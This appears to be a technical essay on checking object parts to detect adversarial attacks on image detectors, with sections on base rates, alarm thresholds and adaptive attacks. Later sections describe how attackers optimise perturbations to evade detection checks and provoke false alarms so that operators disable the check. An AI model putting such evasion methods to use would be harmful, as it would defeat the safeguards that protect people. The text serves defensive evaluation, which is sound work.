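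| Part | First collection | With street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 106 of 118 (90%) | 403 of 928 (43%) |
| Frame | 50 of 59 (85%) | 84 of 255 (33%) |
| Handlebar | 36 of 50 (72%) | 47 of 255 (18%) |

Mangubat and Gilroy calculate that the handlebar makes up only about 1% of the bicycle's surface, and it had the worst results in both sets. The dataset was small, and the reported figures are not fully consistent. The overall recall of 85.2% reported for the first collection fits the counts, but for the combined set the paper reports 48.0% where the counts imply 37%. By either figure, the model missed more than half the parts once street scenes were included.

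The choice of photographs can hide this problem. The street scenes came from the Tsinghua-Daimler cyclist benchmark. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets, the benchmark's training annotations cover only cyclists who are larger than 60 pixels, less than 10% occluded or cut off, and free of motion blur. Tuning a part check on those cyclists would leave out most of the cases that cause false alarms.

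### From missed parts to rejected bicycles

Suppose that the check requires a wheel, a saddle and a handlebar, and that the part finder detects each with probability 0.83, the recall of Faster R-CNN for present parts on DelftBikes. If the misses are independent, it finds all three in

0.83³ ≈ 0.57

of cases, so the check rejects 43% of real bicycles. If two of the three are enough, the share that passes is

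0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 ≈ 0.92

and the check rejects 8%.

The 83% figure is too high for this purpose, because Kayhan and colleagues did not count occluded parts as present. On DelftBikes, 66.5% of the listed parts were intact or damaged and another 14% were occluded. If Faster R-CNN found none of the occluded parts, its recall over all the parts the bicycles had would be 0.83 × 66.5 / 80.5, or about 69%. The true value is higher, since some occluded parts were only partly hidden. The table gives the share of real bicycles rejected at three levels of recall, the last of which is Mangubat and Gilroy's overall figure with street scenes.

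| Recall per part | All three required | Two of three | One of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 43% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 69% | 67% | 23% | 3% |
| 48% | 89% | 53% | 14% |

Independence is a poor assumption here. A parked van that hides the saddle usually hides the back wheel too, and a bicycle so far away that its handlebar is a smudge has equally small pedals. Suppose that 20% of bicycles are half hidden and the part finder detects each of their parts with probability 0.35, while for the other 80% the probability is 0.95. The average recall is still 83%, but the rejections change:

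| Rule | Misses independent | Misses clustered |
|---|---|---|
| All three required | 43% | 31% |
| Two of three | 8% | 15% |
| One of three | 0.5% | 5.5% |

When missed parts cluster on the same bicycles, the strict rule rejects fewer bicycles, because several misses on one bicycle cause only one rejection. The lenient rules reject more, because they rely on a second or third part being found when the first is not. If the misses always occurred together, all three rules would reject 17% of bicycles.

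In this example, 96% of the false alarms under the two-of-three rule come from the half-hidden bicycles. An average false-alarm rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate at a busy junction, which could be several times higher than on an open road. An operator should measure the rate separately for hidden, distant and clearly visible objects.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a moderate false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of detections that are attacked, D the share of attacked detections that the check flags, and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

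πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

With UnMask's 96.75% detection and 9.66% false alarms, and one attacked detection in 1,000, this is

0.001 × 0.9675 / (0.001 × 0.9675 + 0.999 × 0.0966) ≈ 0.01

so about one alarm in a hundred is real. In the UnMask experiment, half the images were attacked, and the same two rates made 91% of the alarms real. The frequency of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and a high one for most cameras. At one in a million, about one alarm in 100,000 would be real.

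The absolute number of false alarms is also a problem. If a camera records 30 frames a second and each frame contains ten objects, there are 300 detections a second. At a false alarm rate of 9.66%, the check would raise about 29 false alarms every second.

People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they judge a test for it, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied this point to detecting computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited his argument and found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. UnMask's false-alarm rate is about ten times the usual one. If one detection in 1,000 is attacked, a check with UnMask's detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be real.

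*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends comparing detectors only over the range of false-alarm rates that an operator could handle. UnMask's area under the curve of 0.95 to 0.97 covers every rate from 0 to 100%, so it does not show how many attacks the method would catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Expecting only the parts that should be visible

The program can avoid some false alarms by not counting a missing part against the label when that part was unlikely to be visible. It first estimates which parts the image should show. If a detected wheel is much narrower than it is high, the bicycle is pointing towards or away from the camera. If the box touches the edge of the image, part of the object may lie outside. If a person's outline covers the middle of the bicycle, the pedals are probably behind a leg.

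The program then uses part rates measured for that view. Suppose, using invented rates, that the part finder reports a pedal on 70% of parked bicycles seen from the side, on 25% of bicycles with a rider, and by mistake on 5% of kick scooters. If it finds no pedal on a parked "bicycle", the odds shift towards a scooter by a factor of 0.95/0.30, or about 3. With a rider, the factor is only 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3, so the missing pedal is almost no evidence.

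The visibility estimate must not depend on which parts the part finder reports. Mangubat and Gilroy's method adds up the surface area of the parts that their model finds and treats the rest of the bicycle as occluded. That may be adequate for grading how well hidden a known bicycle is. In a part check, however, it would count every missing part as hidden, so a false "bicycle" with no parts would pass as a fully hidden one. Better evidence of occlusion comes from the outlines of other objects, the image edge, or a sensor that measures which object is nearer.

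Allowing for hidden parts weakens protection in crowded scenes. If a bicycle's box is three-quarters covered, the check requires hardly any parts and will accept almost any label that the few visible ones don't contradict. An attacker may also benefit from creating a false "person" detection in front of the object, because the check would then treat the missing parts as hidden.

### Giving no verdict on small objects

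A check can also give no verdict, instead of accepting or rejecting an object. Human annotators already do this. *PACO* had masks for 274,000 objects in its still images, but only 209,400 of them received part outlines. Annotators skipped objects because of low resolution, motion blur or heavy occlusion. If people cannot mark the parts on nearly a quarter of the objects, a program should not treat missing parts on such objects as suspicious.

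For a vehicle, a minimum object size in pixels limits the distance at which the check works. With a camera in which an object 1 m long at a distance of 1 m would span 1,000 pixels, a bicycle 1.7 m long, seen from the side, spans fewer than 96 pixels beyond about 18 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 18 m in 1.3 seconds and needs about 14 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². A check that gave no result below 96 pixels would therefore have about 0.3 seconds to finish before the car had to start braking. A longer lens, more pixels, or a lower size limit for wheels than for pedals would help.

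Someone who knows the limit can also attack from beyond it. The program should therefore record "no verdict" as a separate result and not count the object as having passed.

### Pooling over video frames

Video offers several looks at the same object. Suppose that the program follows each object from frame to frame and raises an alarm only if the object fails in at least four of five frames. If the frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 9.66% to

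5 × 0.0966⁴ × 0.9034 + 0.0966⁵ ≈ 0.0004

or 0.04%, while detection of an attack that lasts through all five frames would rise from 96.75% to about 99%. With one attacked object in 1,000, about 71% of the alarms would then be real.

Neighbouring frames are far from independent. Five frames at 30 frames a second span a sixth of a second, so a parked van hides the same half of the bicycle in all of them. Frames taken further apart differ more, because the pedals come out from behind the cyclist's legs as they turn and the bicycle moves past the van. The 0.04% is therefore the best case, and the actual gain from using several frames depends on how much the view changes between them.

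Spacing the frames out delays the decision, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 14 m every second. Pooling also misses attacks that last only a frame or two, although these may matter less to a system that already smooths its detections over time. Pooling depends on tracking the object correctly, which is difficult if an attack makes its box jump or flicker.

It is safer to require each part to be found in several frames than to accept it after one detection, which would let hallucinated parts accumulate. If a part finder reports a saddle that isn't there 28% of the time, and its errors are independent from frame to frame, it will do so at least once in five frames with probability 1 − 0.72⁵, or 81%.

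### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

The usual way to set a threshold is to choose a maximum false-alarm rate. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which detects attacks by simplifying an image and comparing the model's outputs before and after, chooses a threshold that no more than 5% of legitimate images exceed. This method needs no examples of attacks or guess about how common they are. But at 300 detections a second, a 5% rate still means 15 false alarms a second, and the 5% limit isn't based on how much damage false alarms or missed attacks do.

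The alternative starts from the costs. Let p be the probability, given the parts found, that the detection is false. Let c₁ be the cost of an alarm on a genuine detection and c₂ the cost of accepting a false one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the detection then costs p · c₂ on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p) · c₁. The alarm is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > c₁ / c₂

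The left side is the odds that the detection is false. These equal the odds before the check, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio L of the observed parts, here for a false detection against a genuine one. The check should therefore raise an alarm when

L > (c₁ / c₂) · (1 − π) / π

Suppose one detection in 1,000 is attacked. If accepting a false detection and raising a false alarm are equally harmful, a detection should be rejected only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely with an attack as without one. If accepting a false detection is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the weighting that Kayhan and colleagues chose for inspection, a ratio of about 100 is enough. If it is a hundred times as harmful, a ratio of about 10 is enough.

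At UnMask's operating point, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9675/0.0966, or about 10 to 1. Responding to it is only just worthwhile if missing an attack does a hundred times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, and does more harm than good if the ratio is ten. The reports behind the alarms vary in strength, though. A wheel on a "bird" had a likelihood ratio of 48 to 1 in the earlier example, so a system that kept the ratio for each report could respond to the strong ones and ignore the rest.

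The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Adding a note to a log does almost no harm, while removing a real cyclist from a car's view of the road may lead to a death. One system can therefore use several thresholds, with a low one for marking a detection as doubtful and a very high one for discarding it.

Two of the quantities, the frequency of attacks and the false-alarm rate, are hard to know. Attackers control how often they attack, so the frequency can jump from zero overnight. *PASA* (2024), a study of detectors for adversarial examples, notes that a threshold set for a certain false-alarm rate on one set of images is highly unlikely to give the same rate on another. The rule is still useful because the designer has to write down the assumptions that a fixed 5% leaves unstated.

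### What to do with a detection that fails

A failed check is evidence that the label is wrong, but it doesn't show why the check failed. The image may contain an unmanipulated bicycle with hidden parts, a real object with a false label, or no object at all. The possible responses handle these cases differently.

| Response | Unmanipulated bicycle | Real object, false label | Fabricated object |
|---|---|---|---|
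| Relabel | may get a wrong class | may get its right class | gets a new class, though nothing is there |
| Discard | disappears | disappears | disappears, correctly |
| Keep and mark as doubtful | stays | stays, class uncertain | stays, may cause needless braking |
| Consult another sensor | stays if the sensor confirms it | stays if confirmed, class uncertain | disappears if the sensor finds nothing |
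| Ask a person | restored after a delay | corrected after a delay | removed after a delay |

Freitas and colleagues relabel an object that fails the check, which works well when attacks are common. But even with the three classes that shared the fewest parts, their system, UnMask, lowered a ResNet's accuracy on unattacked images by four percentage points. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, relabelling would correct at most one error and add about 40, or perhaps fewer if the system relabels only the images it flags.

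Discarding an object that fails the check suits some uses. If a program counts cyclists in a photo archive, a few missed cyclists hardly change the total. In a car, discarding the object can be dangerous. Suppose a cyclist in a long coat is riding 20 m ahead. The detector correctly reports a bicycle, but the part finder detects only a narrow back wheel, so the check fails. If the program discards the detection, the software that plans the car's path gets no record of the cyclist.

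With UnMask's detection and false-alarm rates and one attack in 1,000, about 99 of every 100 discarded detections would be genuine. The other one would often be a real object that the attack had caused the detector to mislabel. Discarding a detection is right only when the object was fabricated, and parts alone do not reliably distinguish a fabricated bicycle from a real one whose parts are hidden.

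A safer rule for a vehicle is to discard the class of an object that fails the check but still treat the object as an obstacle. The car keeps the box, labels it "unknown object" and plans for the most vulnerable thing it could plausibly be, leaving the distance it would leave for a cyclist. This causes needless braking for fabricated objects and perhaps for false alarms, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. A gentle early response, such as easing off the accelerator, reduces this risk while the program collects more frames.

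Another sensor can check whether anything is there. Radar and lidar measure distance with radio waves and laser light, so changing the camera's pixels cannot create an echo. A solid echo at the right place is evidence that the object is real, but it does little to confirm the object's class. A missing echo is weaker evidence that the object was fabricated, since a distant bicycle is thin and may return only a few points. A second camera helps less if both cameras feed similar detectors, because an altered object in the scene could fool both.

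People are good at this task, whether the bicycle is half hidden or the image altered, but there are too many alarms for them to check. If a person needs five seconds for each, 29 alarms a second would keep about 145 people busy with one camera. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same problem in detecting malicious computer commands. It found far more false positives than expected and warns that they would probably flood analysts and obscure the real attacks. Adjusting the model to reduce false positives risked missing more attacks.

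Pooling could make human review feasible. In the best case above, the same camera would produce 60 five-frame verdicts a second. At a false alarm rate of 0.04%, that would mean about 87 false alarms an hour, which one person could review in a little over seven minutes. Human review would suit a security camera or a photo service, but it would be too slow for a moving car, which needs an answer within a second.

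### Alarms that an attacker provokes on purpose

An attacker may also want a genuine detection to fail the part check, so that it looks manipulated. This would be a false-positive attack. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes false-positive attacks, such as making a scanner report harmless software as malware, from false-negative attacks, such as making it accept malware.

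Someone can deliberately make a real bicycle fail the check in several ways. They can hang a bag over the saddle and a coat over the frame, which takes no knowledge of neural networks. Someone who can alter the image can change pixels to fool only the part finder, so that the detector still labels the object "bicycle" but the wheels go unreported. If the table also lists parts that a bicycle shouldn't have, such as a beak, a picture of one on a cargo bicycle's box might be enough.

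What an attacker gains from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If it discards objects that fail the check, the attacker can make a bicycle disappear without having to fool the detector, and the system would have been safer without the check. If it relabels them, hiding the chain wheel can change a bicycle's label to motorbike under UnMask's rule with the part lists from PASCAL-Part. If it keeps them and marks them as doubtful, the attacker can at most make the car more cautious, though doing this at a busy junction could still hold up traffic.

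Frequent false alarms can also help an attacker. If operators see hundreds from one street, they may raise the threshold or switch the check off, which makes a real attack more likely to succeed. A program that automatically raises its threshold when alarms become frequent has the same weakness, because an attacker can control the threshold by triggering alarms.

The UnMask experiments don't measure the risk of an attacker causing false alarms, since every attack targeted the classifier's label. A simple test would be to attack the part finder on images that the classifier gets right and count the additional alarms. Covering parts of real bicycles would test an easier way to cause them.

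*Feature Squeezing* points out that flagging an altered image is useful even when the alteration failed to fool the model, because it can reveal an attack early. The same applies to an image altered to trigger a false alarm. Ordinary false alarms should vary with traffic, weather and light, so a sudden cluster around one object or one camera is worth investigating. The system should therefore log each alarm with the image, the label and the parts found, even when it takes no other action.

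## Testing the check against an attacker who knows about it

The attackers in the UnMask experiments tried to fool only the classifier and didn't know about the parts check. The best detection rate, 96.75%, is therefore for images that weren't designed to pass the check, and it doesn't measure how hard it would be to make one that passes.

A check may reject every image that a particular attack algorithm returns, while other images available to the attacker fool both the classifier and the check. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the attacker can raise or lower each number by at most 8 brightness levels, each can take up to 17 values. The algorithm returns only one image from all these combinations.

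Researchers have repeatedly overlooked attackers who know about the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, showed how to bypass ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Many of the methods failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. The two UnMask papers and Xiong's thesis don't include an adaptive attack.

### What an adaptive test measures

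In an adaptive test, the attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that serves two aims at once:

minimise L_label(x + δ) + λ · L_parts(x + δ), with the size of δ at most ε

L_label is low when the detector outputs the class the attacker wants. L_parts is low when the part finder's output satisfies the check for that class. The weight λ balances the two terms, and ε is the attacker's budget. If the attacker wants a bicycle to pass as a bird, the first term pushes the label towards "bird", and the second pushes the part finder to report a beak and a wing instead of wheels.

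The tester has to fix the check's threshold beforehand, on unmanipulated images, at a stated false-alarm rate. Otherwise a stricter threshold could make any check look secure. The result is then

attack success = share of attempts that produce the wrong output × share of those that the check accepts

Both factors are necessary. An attacker who puts all the weight on the parts will satisfy the check but leave the label correct, so the attack fails.

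UnMask is harder to test because its score counts matching part names, and a count gives an attack algorithm no gradient to follow. The tester has to use a smooth substitute, such as the part finder's confidence in each part. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the check may be sound or the substitute may have been a poor approximation of the real score.

### The closest precedent: eyes, noses and mouths

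In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to face recognition. Their method, AmI, protects VGG-Face, a network that names the person in a photograph. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), which builds on AmI, describes the method as based on the premise that an accurate prediction should rely on features people can understand, such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

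AmI uses "witness" neurons inside the network, each responding to one facial feature, instead of a separate part finder. To find the witnesses for the nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses into a face and noted which neurons changed more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose into other faces and noted which neurons changed no more than the median. The witnesses were the neurons that met both conditions. Ten training images were enough to find them, and every layer had fewer than 20 witnesses for each feature.

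The program then makes a second copy of the network in which the witnesses are stronger and the other neurons weaker. Each witness value v becomes

v′ = 1.15 · v + (1 − e^(−(v − min) / (β · σ))) · v

where σ is the standard deviation of the witness values, min is the minimum value, and β is a setting that Tao and colleagues put at 60. If the original and the copy name different people, the program flags the image.

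AmI detected an average of 94% of altered images across seven kinds of attack and raised false alarms on 9.91% of genuine photographs. The test used 100 altered images for each attack and target setting. Feature squeezing detected 55%, with false alarms on 23.32%. AmI's results are close to UnMask's, and its paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

A few months later, Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that AmI was not robust. He made the images without taking the defence into account. He picked a wrong identity at random, altered the photograph until the original network classified it as that person with high confidence, and then tested whether the strengthened copy gave the same identity. If it didn't, he tried again. Every photograph yielded an image that passed, after a median of 25 attempts.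 AmI's detection rate was 0%, lower than its false-alarm rate of 9.9%. No pixel changed by more than 0.01 of the pixel range, which is between two and three of 255 brightness levels. Tao and colleagues had not stated a limit in their paper, so Carlini had to ask them for it.

The images were not optimised against AmI, so this was not an adaptive attack. Carlini expected an attack designed for AmI to succeed just as often and much faster. He claimed success only for an attacker who accepts any wrong identity, not for one who needs to pass as a particular person.

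The 94% and the 0% look contradictory but mostly measure different things. If every attempt has the same chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of

1 − 0.5^(1/25) ≈ 2.7%

so AmI would have caught about 97% of single attempts. It failed because the attacker could keep trying. The same arithmetic applies to a part check. At UnMask's best detection rate, 3.25% of attacked images pass. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 21 of them and a 96% chance after 100. Attempts on the same photograph are probably not independent, and a bicycle whose wheels are in plain view may fail every time. But a single-attempt detection rate says little about an attacker who can practise on a copy of the system, where failed attempts raise no alarm.

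Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, later repeated both studies. With β at the published value of 60, they could not reproduce the original detection rates. They obtained them exactly after choosing a different β for different attacks:

| Attack | Published detection rate | Repeated with β = 60 | Repeated with tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first label as target | 97% | 19% | 97% (β = 8) |
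| Patch, next label as target | 98% | 40% | 98% (β = 8) |
| Glasses, first label as target | 85% | 36% | 85% (β = 19) |
| Glasses, next label as target | 85% | 44% | 85% (β = 16.5) |
| One-step change to all pixels | 91% | 66% | 91% (β = 12) |
| Repeated small changes | 90% | 61% | 90% (β = 14) |

A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so they can't choose the setting to suit it. Ma and colleagues also found that results varied with the operating system and the software framework.

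Ma and colleagues reproduced Carlini's result at β = 60, but with β = 5 AmI detected all the examples of his kind that had previously escaped it. They conclude that AmI can still work against his attack. This doesn't follow for an attacker who adjusts, because the attack procedure keeps only images that pass the check at its current setting. There is no reason to expect images selected at β = 60 to pass at β = 5, and the attacker would select new ones at β = 5. A lower β should also make the two networks disagree more often on genuine photographs, because it strengthens the witness neurons more. By the formula, a witness neuron three standard deviations above the minimum grows by a factor of 1.60 at β = 5, compared with 1.20 at β = 60. Ma and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the new setting.

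AmI tests whether the network's answer depends on the eyes, nose and mouth. All faces have these features, so AmI can't reject a name because a part is missing or unexpected, whereas a part check can reject the label "bird" when it finds a wheel. AmI's failure is therefore more a warning about how defences are tested than evidence about whether checking parts works.

### Checks on which objects appear together

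Another family of defences compares objects with each other instead of with their parts. For example, a speed limit sign beside a stop line is suspicious because a junction is more likely to have a stop sign.

Yin, Li and colleagues, in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021), built such a check from a language model. Their program divides the image into a grid and writes each detected object as a "word" made up of its grid cell and class. A street scene might become the sentence "4, person; 4, bicycle; 5, car". The program hides one word at a time, and a BERT-type model trained on such sentences predicts the hidden word from the others. If the predictions fit the detections poorly, the program flags the image. An attack that changed "bicycle" to "sofa" would produce a combination that was rare in the training data.

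The area under the curve was above 0.72 in most tests. This was 12% to 69% better than feature squeezing and about 5% worse than SCEME, the same group's earlier check. But the language model works with any object detector, because its only input is the list of detections. Yin and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, which they called the strongest possible attack. Their attacker didn't use the language model, so the test was grey-box in the terms used here.

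Much the same group then attacked its own kind of defence in *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021). The target was SCEME, which takes a "context profile" of each object from the inner layers of the detector Faster R-CNN. For each class, a small network called an autoencoder learns to reproduce the profiles of genuine objects. A profile that it reproduces badly counts as suspicious. ADC optimises the image to cause a false detection while producing profiles that the autoencoders reproduce well. The attack could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, and the false-alarm rate was 10%. The table gives the results on PASCAL VOC. The last column for each attack is the product of the two published rates, which is the share of all attempts that succeeded completely.

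| Goal | Ordinary: fools detector | Ordinary: passes check | Ordinary: both | Adaptive: fools detector | Adaptive: passes check | Adaptive: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80% |
| Hiding | 98.6% | 30.1% | 30% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86% |
| Fabrication | 90.5% | 43.6% | 39% | 68.2% | 96.4% | 66% |

The second aim made relabelling and fabrication attacks less successful against the detector. But overall success at relabelling rose from about one attempt in five to four in five. On COCO, whose scenes contain more objects, it rose from 11% to 73%.

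Secrecy hardly helped. In another test, the attacker knew the design of the defence but had neither its weights nor its training data, and built a substitute from other photographs. Relabelling then succeeded in 81% of attempts, about as often as with full knowledge. (*ADC* calls this attacker "gray-box", in a different sense from the one used here.)

In one example from the paper, the attack relabelled a car as a bicycle and also made the detector report a person overlapping it. The attack had no explicit instruction to add a person, but the false rider made the scene more consistent because bicycles in photographs often have riders.

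*GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plans this kind of consistency. Its program searches annotated photographs for a layout that resembles the victim image and contains the desired class. It then copies suitable labels onto the other objects and passes the plan to TOG, the attack by Chow and colleagues. In tests on COCO photographs, the attacker had full access to the detector and could change each pixel by at most 30 levels. In 85% to 89% of attempts, the chosen object took the desired class and passed a simple test of which classes occur together. When the whole layout also had to resemble that of an annotated photograph, success fell to 20% to 22%. Against detectors that the attacker couldn't access, it was 2% to 4%.

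In the same experiments, a crude attack that gave every object in the scene the same false label passed the simple test in 89% to 91% of attempts, which shows that a logical rule can still accept absurd scenes. Bao and colleagues scored their attacks with their own measures and with human raters, but did not run them against the language-model check. *GLOW* therefore shows that an attacker can plan for consistency, but not that such plans defeat that check.

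### What carries over to parts

The method of attack carries over directly because SCEME's autoencoders and UnMask's part finder are both neural networks, and an attacker who has them, or good substitutes, can include their output in the optimisation. The 81% success rate with a substitute also suggests that a defender shouldn't rely on keeping the part finder's weights secret, and the class-part table would be even harder to keep secret.

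These success rates do not apply to a check on parts, because context constrains the attacker less than parts do. A car park can plausibly contain a person, a bicycle or a bench, and the attacker can often put a helpful false object on empty background. But if the attacker wants a bicycle to be detected as a bird, the wheels occupy the pixels where the bird's body would have to be, so the attacker has to suppress strong evidence of the wheels as well as add false evidence of a body. SCEME also took its profiles from the protected detector, whereas a part finder can have its own backbone and training data.

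In another respect, a part check is easier to attack. When Yin and colleagues could change only the pixels inside the target's box, relabelling succeeded in 59% of attempts instead of 80%, because much of the context lay outside the box. A part check uses evidence that lies almost entirely inside the box, so the same restriction would protect it much less.

Allowing for hidden parts is also risky, because with the false rider in the image, the check would excuse the missing pedals on the relabelled car. An adaptive test has to include attacks that try to exploit this allowance.

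ADC also succeeded less often in images with more objects, perhaps because the attacker had to keep more things consistent. More visible parts might make the attack harder in the same way. It would then be easier to pass a bicycle off as a motorbike than as a bird, because most of the visible parts could stay as they are.

### Detection and segmentation in 2026

A more recent result seems to point the other way. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare the output of an object detector with that of a segmenter that outlines whole objects. This resembles a part check in that two models with different tasks look at the same pixels. A detection counts as consistent if both models find an object of the same class in nearly the same place. The score for an image is

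C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

where C_det is the share of the detector's objects that have a match, and C_seg is the same share for the segmenter. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmenter eight, and six match, then C_det is 0.6, C_seg is 0.75 and C is about 0.67. The program flags images with a low score.

The tests used 1,000 driving photographs, 30 pairs of models and a limit of 16 levels per pixel. When the attacker targeted only one model, the area under the curve was above 0.85 for every pair and reached 0.999 for the best. Chen and colleagues then tried two attacks on both models together. Their results for one pair, with mean average precision in per cent, were:

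| Images | Consistency C | Detector's precision | Segmenter's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.91 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| Attack on the detector | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Attack on the segmenter | 0.06 | 18.2 | 0.01 |
| Joint attack | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.52 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The joint attack only increased the sum of the two models' errors and did not push the models towards the same mistake. One model could report a bus where the other reported three riders. The remaining inconsistency is therefore unsurprising and gives little evidence of how the check would perform against an attacker who tries to pass it.

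The adaptive attack did optimise for consistency, but indirectly, through an added term for the similarity between the two models' raw proposals before duplicate boxes were removed. The check counts matching boxes and labels after that removal, and similar raw proposals don't guarantee a match. The attack therefore optimised a substitute for the consistency score C, as a test of UnMask would also have to. This raised C only from 0.34 to 0.52, and even with 99.5% of the weight on the added term, the area under the curve was still 0.95. Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence is effective against adaptive attacks, but they also note that the attack's formula could be improved.

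A more natural adaptive attack would give both models the same false target, for example "bicycle" in the box where the car is. If both models predicted that target, their outputs would agree without a separate term for consistency in the attack's objective. Both attacks in the study pushed the models away from the correct answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. An attacker who wants to change only one object would also leave most of the matches in the scene intact, so a score for the whole image might barely fall.

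The joint attack became easier to detect as the limit on pixel changes increased, which is another sign that it was not designed to evade detection. An attacker can always make smaller changes than the limit allows, so a higher limit should never make the best attack worse at avoiding detection. UnMask's results had the same pattern when the per-pixel limit doubled.

This also affects the choice of models. Chen and colleagues got their best results from pairs of models with similar architectures and backbones, because an attack on one model spread to the other and damaged it differently. They recommend such pairs only against the attacker they studied, who targets one model. Similar models may well be the worst choice against an attacker who wants both to make the same mistake, so the study doesn't justify letting the part finder share the detector's backbone.

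### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

A theoretical argument also lets us judge claims about detection without running an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that anyone with a reliable detector of adversarial examples could turn it into a classifier that resists attacks half as large as those the detector catches.

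Here, a part check and the classifier it protects count as one system, which outputs either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on a photograph up to distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε of it, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting the original counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

If the system accepts an image, the new classifier outputs the system's label for it. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and outputs the system's label for that image. If there is none, it guesses.

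Suppose that an attacker has altered a photograph of a bicycle by at most ε/2 and that the system is robust on the original up to ε. The search must find an image, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered photograph and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered photograph and therefore within ε of the original. Since the system accepts that image, its label must be "bicycle", so the new classifier is right whichever image the search finds.

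Tramèr uses this construction to test whether a claimed detection rate is plausible. It is not a practical classifier, because searching all nearby images would take far too long. But it needs no additional training data, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. So if a claimed detection rate implies a classifier far better than any known one, the claim is probably wrong.

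To apply the test, he turns published rates into a lower bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

He examined 14 detection methods, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on small photographs at a whole-image limit of 2.9 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a limit of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 papers had used no adaptive attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the methods.

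UnMask was not among the 14, but the formula is easy to apply to it. At its best point it missed 3.25% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9.66% of originals, and the classifier's ordinary error was about 2%. The implied robust accuracy is

1 − (0.0966 + 0.0325 + 0.02) ≈ 85%

at a whole-image limit of 300, and therefore 85% for a classifier at a limit of 150. This isn't absurd. In the same experiments, a network with adversarial training labelled 86% of images correctly under attacks of up to 300, though that figure also comes from a few fixed attacks. There were only three classes, which makes the task much easier than the 1,000-class ImageNet problems in Tramèr's comparison. The test thus gives no reason to reject this particular claim, but no support for it either. For the larger per-pixel limit of 16, Freitas and colleagues give an area under the curve but no pair of error rates, and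 the formula needs such a pair.

The argument also requires a distance measure in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Limits on how much each pixel or the whole image can change satisfy this. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels changed, does not, because covering two small patches in opposite corners of a photograph would take one huge patch. The proof concerns a single label per image, so someone would have to define what counts as an error for each box before applying it to an object detector.

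Part checks might escape the pessimistic conclusion because their part finder is trained on outlines of parts, such as wheels and beaks, which ordinary classifiers lack. If data limits robustness, these outlines might raise the limit. But by the same theorem, parts that made detection robust would also make classification robust, though only to perturbations half as large. Recognisers built from parts, such as ROCK, try to make classification robust directly.

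### A checklist for a claimed result

These questions apply to any published claim that a part check stops attacks:

1. **Did the attacker know about the check?** Terms such as "white-box" may refer only to the detector. Look for separate statements about the detector, the part finder and the class-part table.
2. **What did the attack optimise?** It should aim for a specific false output and for acceptance by the check. If it used a substitute for the check's score, the paper should show that improving the substitute also improves the real score.
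3. **What was the budget?** The paper should state it and test several sizes. If a larger budget makes the attack easier to detect, the attack was not seeking to evade the check.
4. **What was the false-alarm rate?** The threshold should come from unmanipulated images and stay fixed. An area under the curve alone isn't enough.
5. **What counted as success?** The useful figure is the share of all attempts in which the output was wrong and the check accepted it.
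6. **Could the attacker choose the false label?** For a bicycle, the test should include "motorbike" as well as "bird".
7. **How many attempts did the attacker get?** A detection rate for single attempts should come with the rate after, say, 100 attempts on the same photograph.
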